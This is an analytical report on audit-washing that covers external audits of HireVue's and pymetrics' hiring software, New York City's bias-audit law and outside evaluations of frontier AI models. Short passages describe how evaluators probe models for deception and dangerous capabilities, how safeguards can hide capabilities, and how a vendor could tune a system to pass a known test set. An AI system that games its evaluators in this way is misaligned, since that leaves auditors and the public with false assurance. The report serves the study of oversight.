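# Audit-washing and auditee control over external audits of hiring algorithms and frontier AI models

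## What is an external audit, and when does it become audit-washing?

An external audit is an examination of an organisation's products or practices by outsiders, against stated criteria. It is modelled on the financial audit. *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022), a paper for the think tank German Marshall Fund, traces financial audits to mid-nineteenth-century England, where the law first required them to protect shareholders from company directors, and to the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which made audited accounts compulsory for public companies. More recently, regulators, researchers and companies have applied the idea to software used in hiring decisions, and then to large general-purpose AI models. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023.

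An audit has three parties: the auditee, which is the company whose system or practices are examined; the auditor, who examines them; and the reader of the report, who may be a job applicant, a customer, an investor or a regulator. Readers need an auditor because they usually can't repeat the work themselves, so the terms of the audit matter. If the auditee has picked the questions and held back awkward records, even a scrupulous auditor's report can mislead the reader.

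### Who does the examining

A company's own employees carry out internal examinations. They have the most access to the system, but they publish the least about it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) mentions an exception that became public in 2018, in which Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. In a commissioned examination, the company contracts outsiders, as the vendor HireVue did when the consultancy ORCAA examined its interview software. A fully independent examiner has no contract with the company. ProPublica's journalists had no contract with Northpointe when they showed that its scores for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

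These arrangements are usually labelled first-, second- and third-party audits, but researchers define "third-party" differently. Costanza-Chock and colleagues reserve the term for auditors with no contractual tie to the auditee. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies it to ostensibly independent parties engaged specifically to do the audit, and gives the example of a non-profit that Facebook itself engaged. Under this second definition, a company can correctly describe an audit it paid for as a third-party audit.

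### Selection rates and model evaluations

The basic measurement in an audit of hiring software is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for engineering jobs, and the software selects 60 of the men (30%) and 30 of the women (20%). The impact ratio for women is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67.

American regulators judge that number by a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so 0.67 falls short of the 0.8 line. A low ratio does not prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer may still show that the procedure is job-related and necessary to the business. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures,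 which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted on 25 August 1978, according to the EEOC's official questions and answers, *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*. The EEOC now wants to withdraw the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review wrote in 2026 that the EEOC projected a final action for November of that year but had not yet issued one, and that other agencies would remain free to apply the guidelines.

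The ratio is easy to calculate once somebody has decided which applicants to include. Suppose the same software also screens 100 men and 150 women for support jobs, and selects 20 of the men (20%) and 45 of the women (30%). The men's selection rate is then 0.67 times the women's. If both jobs are combined in one table, the software has selected 80 of 300 men (26.7%) and 75 of 300 women (25%), and the ratio is 0.94. Each job's ratio is below the line when calculated separately, but the combined ratio passes comfortably, even though every figure in the table is correct.

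A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and there is no set formula for evaluating one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish several activities that people often confuse. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as the amount of computing power a company says it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. They call either activity, or both together, an assessment, and reserve "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based process that gives assurance that a company's information is accurate or that it meets a standard. For frontier AI, they also want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, and by that standard they judged that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist in December 2025. Outside assessment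 did exist and was growing, and most of it examined what models can do and, increasingly, what they tend to do, such as deceive.

Much of this practice consists of dangerous capability evaluations, in which evaluators set a model tasks to see how far it could, for instance, help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. The most worrying error is a false negative, where the model has a dangerous capability but the evaluators don't find it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain how this happens. The commercial version of a model has safeguards that make it refuse certain requests, and these can hide what the underlying model can do. Limits on the number of queries can also leave too few runs for a statistically meaningful result. Evaluators therefore do better with a version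 that doesn't refuse, and with access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers, which helps them tell a refusal from a real inability.

So a reassuring result only describes what the auditors tried, for how long and with what tools, and how far the model got. An impact ratio of 0.94 can mislead depending on which data were chosen, but anyone with the data can recompute it. A failure to find a dangerous capability is only as informative as the search was thorough, and the auditee often decides how thorough the search can be.

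### What the auditor may see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary for access. With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and read the outputs, which is enough to run a test set or try to trick the system by hand. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and allows fine-tuning, which is further training. An auditor with white-box access can use algorithms to search for failures that a black-box auditor has to guess at, and can fine-tune the model to see whether a dormant capability emerges. The paper also describes an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any procedure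 on the model but not copy its weights, and is meant to address companies' fear of leaks.

Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. For hiring software, this material can matter more than the model. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from an employer's records of past applicants without using the software, but then has to trust that the records are complete.

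How much access is enough depends partly on the audit's purpose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because querying a system yields concrete evidence of how it behaves. Casper and colleagues call the same access insufficient for a rigorous audit, which is compatible with treating it as a minimum. Charnock and colleagues add that access to the model, information about it and time to work on it are separate things to grant. That seems right, because full access to a model's internals is of limited use to an auditor who has three days and no documentation.

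### Audit-washing and its neighbours

Goodman and Trehu base the term "audit-washing" on "greenwashing", the practice of gaining a reputation for environmental care through cosmetic steps. An audit that is inadequate or lacks clear standards gives false assurance that a company complies with laws or norms, and the company gets credit for complying. At worst, they argue, the audit excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce.

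Their remedy is to ask four questions about any audit. "Who" covers the auditor's qualifications, independence and access to data. "What" covers which part of the system the auditor examines, whether the code alone or also the people who set its objectives and can overrule it, and at what stage of the system's life. "Why" covers the purpose, such as compliance with a particular law, conformity with an ethical code, or assurance that a product works as advertised. "How" covers the methods and, above all, the standard that separates a pass from a fail.

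One of their cases shows what happens when the last answer is poor. The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases on condition that the company obtains outside assessments of its privacy programme. These assessments measure the company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it lost several court rulings, some in cases suggesting that it had violated federal wiretapping law. This is a fairly pure example of audit-washing, because an outside party produced a favourable document using a criterion that could hardly have led to any other result.

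Other failings look similar but need different remedies. Fairwashing means making a system appear fairer to an examiner than it is in use. The deception is in the system or the evidence, and the auditor may be among those deceived. For example, a vendor might learn which 500 test applications an auditor will submit and adjust the software's scores on only those. Casper and colleagues warn that this is possible in any black-box test whose contents the developer knows, and researchers have since worked out formally how far such manipulation can go.

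An honest audit with a narrow scope can leave out a great deal without deceiving anyone. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested commercial face recognition software without measuring whether error rates differed between demographic groups. When it did measure this, in 2019, it found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji and colleagues count the earlier tests as an audit failure, but they were not audit-washing as long as nobody used them to suggest that the software worked equally well for everyone. Audit-washing happens when someone uses an audit to suggest more than it showed, and even a sound audit can be used this way. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, advertised 100% accuracy across all demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties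 Union. That figure had no bearing on the lawsuits over how the company had collected its images of faces.

Plain non-compliance is even easier to distinguish from audit-washing. In March 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published its examination of nine algorithms used across the Dutch government. Three met its published framework and six did not. Nobody gained credit from the six that failed, and readers learned what was wrong with them.

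Facebook's civil rights audit is hard to classify. The company commissioned it in 2018, and the 89-page final report appeared in July 2020. The auditors called some of Facebook's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook answered that it would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and nothing obliged it to do more. Goodman and Trehu use the case to illustrate the risk of audit-washing. It is a weak example if the term means taking credit for something an audit does not establish, because the auditors found failures and reported them publicly, though without any consequence for Facebook.

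In all these cases, five decisions largely determine what an audit can show. Scope is the choice of products, claims, groups, data and questions to examine. Access is what the auditor may see and do. Timing is how long the audit lasts and how close it falls to a product's release. Staffing is who does the examining, and who chooses and pays them. Publication is what readers get to see, and who may cut material beforehand. Raji and colleagues observe that a third-party audit may be indistinguishable in practice from an internal one when the auditee selects and pays the auditor, determines scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

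### The evidence of 2022, and what has come since

Costanza-Chock and colleagues conducted the first broad survey of people who audit AI systems. They listed 438 individuals at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an AI audit. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven linked to any documentation and four to actual results. Several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing more. Yet 82% of all respondents wanted the law to require some disclosure, with an almost even split between releasing everything and releasing only key metrics.

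Auditors in the survey also had little leverage. About 65% lacked a commitment from the auditee to fix what they found, and 80% had recommended changes that the auditee never made. No internal auditor reported lacking necessary data or technical access, but 58% of commissioned auditors and half of independent auditors did. Those last two figures are based on at most sixteen and eleven people, respectively, and the survey's respondents were mainly American, British and European, so the results give only a rough picture of a young field.

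*Outsider Oversight* examined what decades of auditing in other industries had taught. The clearest lesson is that it matters who pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. Car owners who can choose their own inspector choose lenient ones. Across nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. A study of PricewaterhouseCoopers' factory monitoring found that the accounting firm's audits had missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. All the audit systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed gave the auditor some privileged access to confidential information, which weakens the argument that trade secrets make such access impossible for AI.

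The evidence for other remedies was weaker. Studies of mandatory auditor rotation had mixed results, since a new auditor brings a fresh perspective but knows less, and publishing food inspection results improved hygiene in some places but not in others. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of evidence is incomplete and that the features may work only in combination. The findings are also hard to apply to frontier AI. An emissions inspector compares a reading with a legal limit, and an auditor of hiring software can do something similar with an impact ratio, but there is no agreed limit yet for most of what frontier evaluators look for.

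Both papers predate the New York law's entry into force and most outside testing of frontier models, but later work reports similar problems. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, add a reason why standards stay thin: ChatGPT changed so much that a standard written for it at launch would have been out of date by the end of 2023. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier models still had only the access of an ordinary user. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI systems fit together, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents didn't specify an auditor's role.

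*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence in steps, from self-review up to an auditor whom someone other than the auditee appoints and pays, with access rights the auditor can enforce. According to the paper, most third-party algorithmic audits are still one step below the top, done by a separate organisation that the auditee pays. The paper also raises two questions that hardly came up in 2022. One is whether an AI system used as an auditor runs on the same underlying model as the system it examines, in which case the two are likely to share blind spots. The other is whether the auditee could have altered the evidence undetected, since even white-box access is not enough if the auditor can't confirm that the files are genuine.

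## How did hiring-software vendors shape the first published audits of their products?

Until 2020, most of what outsiders knew about the fairness of hiring software came from the companies selling it. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) recorded what 18 vendors of pre-employment assessments had disclosed about how they built their models and checked them for bias. They had only public statements to work from and noted how little anyone knew about the use of these methods in practice.

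In 2020 two vendors hired outside auditors. HireVue, which sells video interviews and tests, chose the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). Pymetrics, a startup that screens applicants with online games, chose computer scientists at Northeastern University. Both vendors paid their auditors and helped to set the scope, and both audits reached favourable conclusions. However, the two audits differ greatly in how informative they are.

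### HireVue: one use case, examined through documents and interviews

Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, heads the consultancy ORCAA, which did the audit in April and May 2020. Its eight-page published account, *Description of Algorithmic Audit*, is dated 15 December 2020.

The audit covered one use case, HireVue's pre-built assessments for people early in their careers, including students. Candidates answer interview questions on a webcam and play psychometric games. The software uses both to score them on eight competencies, such as communication, adaptability and cognitive ability, and then ranks them. The employer interviews those at the top, rejects those at the bottom and has a person review the rest.

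HireVue also sells custom assessments, which predict something a particular client cares about, such as sales or performance reviews. ORCAA did not examine these. It warned that the case it had examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. HireVue chose the case, and ORCAA had encouraged it to pick a challenging one, thinking that more could be learned from hard cases.

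ORCAA described its method as an extended conversation. It read HireVue's documents and interviewed the company's data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff. It also spoke to a HireVue client, an AI fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It asked them how the assessment could fail and what that would mean for them, arranged the answers in a grid, and worked with HireVue to pick out the most pressing concerns. HireVue then drew up a list of tasks for each concern.

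ORCAA's audit of HireVue turned up problems that a table of selection rates would miss. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of video answers for human scoring because they had too little content, and an analysis during the audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a main cause, and minority candidates gave them more often. HireVue began scoring short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap between groups in how often answers went to a human. ORCAA gave no figures on whether the candidates who gave short answers then did better or worse. HireVue also found suggestive evidence that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment halfway, and it was still studying whether accents affected scores.

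ORCAA mostly described HireVue's own testing on the central question of whether scores differ between groups. HireVue calculates an impact ratio for each model. It treats a ratio above 0.8 as no evidence of a practically significant problem if the sample has at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. A second test checks whether chance could explain the difference. If both tests find a problem, HireVue does not release the assessment. These rules are sensible, but the report contains no actual ratio for any HireVue product, and ORCAA did not describe running any tests of its own on HireVue's models or applicant data. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word on which fixes were already in place.

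ORCAA still concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It added that HireVue ensures every assessment complies with the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age. Even if "every" meant only the pre-built assessments, that is a strong conclusion to draw from documents and interviews.

### What HireVue told the public

HireVue announced the result in a January 2021 press release that quoted ORCAA's favourable sentence but changed only the opening words, from "The assessments" to "[HireVue] assessments". ORCAA's report was about pre-built assessments, but a reader could easily take HireVue's version to mean the whole product range. HireVue's blog post *Industry leadership* put the company's name inside the quotation marks without the brackets. The press release also called the audited case "a representative use case", which is hard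 to reconcile with ORCAA's warning. HireVue defended the description in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), saying that it had worked with ORCAA to choose a case that overlapped substantially with the assessments most of its candidates take.

*ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), the notice announcing the report on the consultancy's website, sent readers to HireVue for a copy. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, they then had to sign a legal agreement before they could read it. People who saw the favourable sentence in the press release therefore couldn't read the report's qualifications without accepting HireVue's terms.

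HireVue also announced the audit together with the end of its controversial facial analysis, though it had discontinued that feature in March 2020 after internal research on the alternatives (Maurer, 2021, *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*). ORCAA correctly recorded that the change began before the audit, with older models losing the feature at their annual reviews. But a headline such as Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) could easily suggest that the audit had caused the change.

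Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the bias-monitoring startup Arthur, told The Markup that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing material and was undermining the legitimacy of the whole field. Her complaint was about audit-washing by HireVue, and it holds even if ORCAA did useful work.

HireVue commissioned another audit from Richard Landers, a professor who runs the consultancy Landers Workforce Science. It covered industrial and organisational psychology, the study of how to select and assess people for work. According to HireVue, Landers interviewed its science team, reviewed close to 1,000 pages of documentation and praised its job analysis, the process of working out what a job requires. Landers Workforce Science's *HireVue IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary* (2021, dated October 2020 in the text) has a section on fairness and test bias that is less than a page long.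 HireVue could therefore cite one audit for its science and another for its fairness, although neither account describes an auditor testing the software on applicants' data.

The reports later became easier to obtain. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) found that the full reports could be downloaded from HireVue's website. The site now has the ORCAA report, the Landers summary, and HireVue's own posts about them. HireVue has also taken on audits to comply with New York City's law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*.

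### Pymetrics: what the contract allowed

An employer that uses pymetrics has its successful staff play twelve games, and pymetrics trains a model to pick out applicants who play similarly. Before releasing the model, pymetrics tests it on past players who volunteered their gender and race. The company promised not to deploy any model whose impact ratio on this test fell below 0.8. The Northeastern audit examined whether the company's software and procedures ensured this.

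The terms of the pymetrics audit are unusually well documented because Christo Wilson, who led it, put the contract and budget online. *Algorithm Audits* also includes the non-compete agreement he had to sign before pymetrics would show him its code.

Pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 in three instalments, the last due within 30 days of the project's end. Payment did not depend on the result, and the auditors had received all of it before they delivered their findings. In their 2021 conference paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues defended taking the money. They argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them and graduate students would end up working for nothing.

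The university kept full editorial control. Pymetrics could read a draft 30 days before publication, have proprietary information removed, and have its repairs described alongside any negative finding. It could also delay release briefly for patent applications, but it could not otherwise edit the results or limit their circulation. It could share the final report only whole and unedited. A similar clause would have made it harder for HireVue to present ORCAA's conclusion without its qualifications.

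Pymetrics used its right of removal. The public version of the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, lacks a section on how the company trains its models. The conference paper describes that process in less detail, so readers miss some technical information but can still follow the audit.

The auditors agreed to a narrow scope. They accepted the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness, the official categories of race and gender, and pymetrics' choice to test models for bias after training. They also agreed to leave out combinations of race and gender, such as Black men or Asian women. According to Wilson and colleagues, the company was interested in such groups, but it might have faced legal disputes if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not recognise.

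The auditors also did not examine whether the games measure real abilities, or whether those abilities predict performance at work. As computer scientists, they considered this beyond their competence. Pymetrics confidentially presented its validation studies to them, and they urged it to publish the results. The audit's omission matters a lot to rejected applicants, because a model can select equal shares of every group and still choose people for irrelevant reasons.

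The audit also left out the yearly checks that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use, which in hindsight was probably the most important omission.

### What the Northeastern team tested

Pymetrics gave the auditors its source code and eight notebooks, which are files of code that a data scientist runs to build a model. One notebook was a blank template, and the other seven came from completed client projects. One of the seven included the full data. Pymetrics drew five more at random from the previous six months and added one in which the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias tests. The auditors assumed that these materials were genuine, and as a check they watched a pymetrics data scientist build and deploy a model.

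The auditors first read the code and found that it calculated the impact ratio correctly and did not use race or gender to train the models. They then altered the employee data that a client would supply, for instance by over-representing white men, to see whether the software would accept a biased model. The software either found a model that passed the four-fifths test or failed to find one.

Data scientists could still bypass the test, because the software didn't prevent them from uploading an unchecked model. To guard against this, Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable protection.

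The auditors' most searching test examined how pymetrics handled missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Black players tended to have more gaps, and demographic groups often played differently, so the filled-in values could misrepresent some groups and might make a biased model look fair. The auditors filled the gaps by six other methods and recalculated the ratios for the model in their full dataset. The model still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile of scores, which is stricter than the 50th and 70th percentiles that pymetrics normally used.

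They also trained new models with each method. In the conference paper, co-written with four pymetrics employees, the auditors wrote that they could find no alternative that outperformed the original in fairness or predictive performance. In the report that they wrote alone, Wilson and colleagues described one model that was fairer at the 80th percentile but recognised fewer of the client's strong employees (68% against 75%). Another was about as fair as the original and recognised slightly more of them (77%). The conference paper does not report these differences, which are small and which the auditors warned might not hold for other data.

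The tests were also less of a surprise to pymetrics than the paper suggests. Wilson and colleagues stated that the company knew only the general subject of the audit and that the auditors might use synthetic data. But the work plan attached to the contract mentioned training samples made up of 100% or 90% white men, so pymetrics had advance notice of one of the main attacks, though not of the work on missing data. There is no sign that it prepared for the attack.

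The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they listed.

### What real applicants' results later showed

One of those limits was that the people in the bias test were past players who had chosen to state their race and gender, and the applicants for a particular job might be quite different. The auditors acknowledged this, but took some reassurance from the yearly checks on deployed models, which they had not audited.

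Six years later, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed what had happened to real applicants. Pymetrics supplied the records, which covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The pooled results look acceptable. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers had used only such pooled figures.

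The results change when each position is tested separately. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 82 (10.6%) had an impact ratio below 0.8 and a gap that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of positions tested. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to these 82 positions. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed the same test. These results show, in real data, the masking effect that the previous section illustrated with engineering and support jobs.

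The Northeastern team did not necessarily make a mistake. They examined how pymetrics screened models before use, and a model can pass when tested on a reference group but fail on actual applicants. The later study is also limited, because only about 40% of applicants stated their race and the researchers could not see how employers used the recommendations. But an applicant who read in 2021 that pymetrics had passed an independent audit would probably have expected failures in fewer than one in ten positions. Fortune (2026) asked Harver, which now owns pymetrics, for comment and received no reply.

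The two projects had much the same publication terms. Bommasani and colleagues also gave pymetrics 30 days to review their work and ask them to remove confidential information. Unlike the 2020 auditors, they had the score of every real applicant, linked to a position.

### Engler's criticism and the replies

Alex Engler compared the two audits soon after they appeared, in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. Engler called the HireVue audit "highly limited", because ORCAA had examined documentation without analysing data or models, and accused HireVue of misrepresenting it. Under a clear set of standards, Engler suggested, it might count only as a case study or review. The pymetrics audit was much more thorough, though Engler noted that the auditors had not disclosed specific bias statistics for finished models. (They did plot the lowest impact ratio for one model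 at various cut-offs.)

Engler worried more broadly about ORCAA's dependence on clients' fees, because academics with other income had done the more thorough job. The worry is well founded, given the experiments Raji and colleagues collected on who pays inspectors. But two cases can't show that fees explain the difference, since the auditors also had different skills and aims. Engler's proposed standards include payment before the results, a representative sample of models, and direct access to some combination of data, code and models. Under these standards, auditors would also stop assuming good faith, an assumption even the Northeastern team made.

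Wilson and colleagues argued that cooperating with the audited company is a workable compromise, in which experts see proprietary code and the company need not fear losing it to competitors. They also defended their audit's narrow scope on the grounds that everybody must agree on an audit's criteria in advance. ORCAA pointed out that most companies commission no audit, and gave HireVue credit for volunteering. Both teams stated the limits of their audits in writing.

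I find these replies fairly convincing for pymetrics, since no outsider could have attacked the model-building code without the company's help. They are less convincing for HireVue, which told HR Brew that it had not limited the information ORCAA could see. If so, the absence of independent tests must be due to the kind of audit the two parties had chosen, not to trade secrets. Limits written in a report are also of little use to readers who can't easily get it.

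Of the contract terms, the auditors' access to code and data for their own tests did the most to make the pymetrics audit more informative. Those tests could have produced an embarrassing result, and the auditors had the right to publish it. Publishing the contract also helped, because readers can check the auditors' account against it and find a discrepancy about the synthetic data. The payment terms probably mattered less. But neither vendor's audit included results for real applicants to each job, so readers could not tell how the software was treating them.

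## What has New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools produced?

HireVue and pymetrics volunteered for their audits, but New York City requires audits of some hiring software, and these must normally use real applicants' results. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), no earlier law had set up a system of third-party audits for AI.

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) is four pages long and left much of the detail to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP published two drafts of a rule, took comments on both and issued the final version in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

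### What the law requires

The law applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), defined as software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. It covers screening at any stage after a person has applied, provided the job is attached to an office in the city. The duties fall on the employer or employment agency, not on the vendor that built the tool.

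An employer may use an AEDT only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. The pymetrics audit had left out the combinations. The law requires no figures on age, disability or religion. The auditor may skip the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the employer must then publish the group's size, its selection or scoring rate, and the reason for skipping it.

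If the tool selects applicants, the auditor compares each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. In one of the rule's examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33.

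The median is a poor guide when an employer interviews only the top scorers. If 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the 20 highest scorers are 16 men and 4 women, and the employer interviews only those 20, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) lists this kind of mismatch between the metrics and how employers use the tools among the audits' main weaknesses.

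Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer doesn't have to file the audit with the city, and the city keeps no public collection of audits.

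At least ten business days before using an AEDT, an employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the rule doesn't require the employer to offer one.

Employers face a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. That may be too low, because each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation.

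### Which tools count

The most important decision is whether the software is an automated employment decision tool (AEDT), and the employer makes it before any auditor arrives. Under the city's rule, software "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

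Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and an interview and a CV review 30% each. The law covers the software. If the employer cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35%, the law no longer covers it. Applicants can't see these weights, and the employer doesn't have to justify them to anyone in advance. As Wright and colleagues point out, two employers can use identical models and have different legal obligations, so an applicant may benefit from an audit at only one of them.

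Other software falls outside the law however much it influences hiring decisions. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), excludes software that searches a CV bank or picks people to invite to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job. The rule also covers only techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. Groves and colleagues note that this leaves out a scoring system whose weights somebody set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

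Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) until most companies considered their tools exempt. The department's account of its drafts partly supports this. The department changed the definition in the second draft "to ensure greater focus", but then widened the list of covered techniques in the final version. Some of the researchers belonged to organisations that had submitted comments on the rule, so they were not entirely neutral.

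### Which auditor and which data

The city has no list of approved auditors. An auditor counts as independent if it can exercise impartial judgment, has had no part in building, selling or using the tool, and has no job with the employer or vendor and no financial stake in either. This excludes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the employer still hires the auditor. A vendor may also commission an independent audit of its own product and supply the data.

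The law doesn't specify exactly what the auditor should examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that a bias audit could cover the tool alone, the whole hiring process around it, or some part of that process.

The data normally have to come from real use of the tool, but they needn't come from a single employer. An employer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' records if it has contributed its own, or if it has never used the tool before. Here is what pooling can do:

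| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 0.67 |
| Pooled | 70 of 200 (35%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.86 |

Each employer's own ratio falls below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, with women having the lower rate at A and men at B. In the pooled table, B's low rate for men lowers the overall rate for men, so A's large gap almost disappears. Both employers may post the pooled ratio of 0.86.

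The rule allows employer A to use a pooled audit even when it has plenty of its own data. In one of the rule's examples, an employer with three years of statistically significant records may choose between an audit of its own data and a pooled audit. According to DCWP's answers, the pooled employers needn't have used the tool to fill the same type of position. The posted summary has to explain the source of the data, so a careful reader could learn that the table was pooled, but couldn't work out how women had fared at employer A.

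Employers can also restrict the records to one region or period, though the audit should explain why. If the auditor decides there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the employer may instead use test data, which don't come from real use of the tool. The department has not set a threshold for statistical significance or requirements for producing test data.

The law doesn't require the employer to act on the ratio, however low it is. The employer in the "culture fit" illustration would comply by posting its 0.33 and could keep using the tool. Federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, but somebody has to bring a case under them.

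### What employers posted

Early results were sparse. *NYC AI Audit Law*, a trade report Fleischer-Black wrote in the law's first months, found five companies' results with tips from lawyers and auditors. Wright and colleagues had found audits from 14 employers and five vendors within a month of the law taking effect. The difference suggests that the count depended heavily on who was looking.

In a larger search between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They searched company websites, LinkedIn and Indeed as a job seeker might, but didn't submit applications. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed, which turned up two more audits.

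Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

These counts don't give a reliable rate for the whole city. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers also added the employers from their earlier search to the sampling pool, which probably raised the share with audits. On the other hand, the students couldn't see notices that employers sent only after someone had applied.

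The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use hiring software, or may have correctly decided that its software isn't covered. It may have posted the audit on a page that the students never reached. But it may also be using a covered tool without knowing about the law, while looking for an auditor, or after choosing to keep a finished audit private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no audit and can't tell whether the employer is in breach or exempt.

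Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. They may have been right, but neither the researchers nor an applicant could check.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap shows how little of the market the published audits cover, but it can't be used to estimate how many companies are breaking the law, because much of that software may not meet the city's definition.

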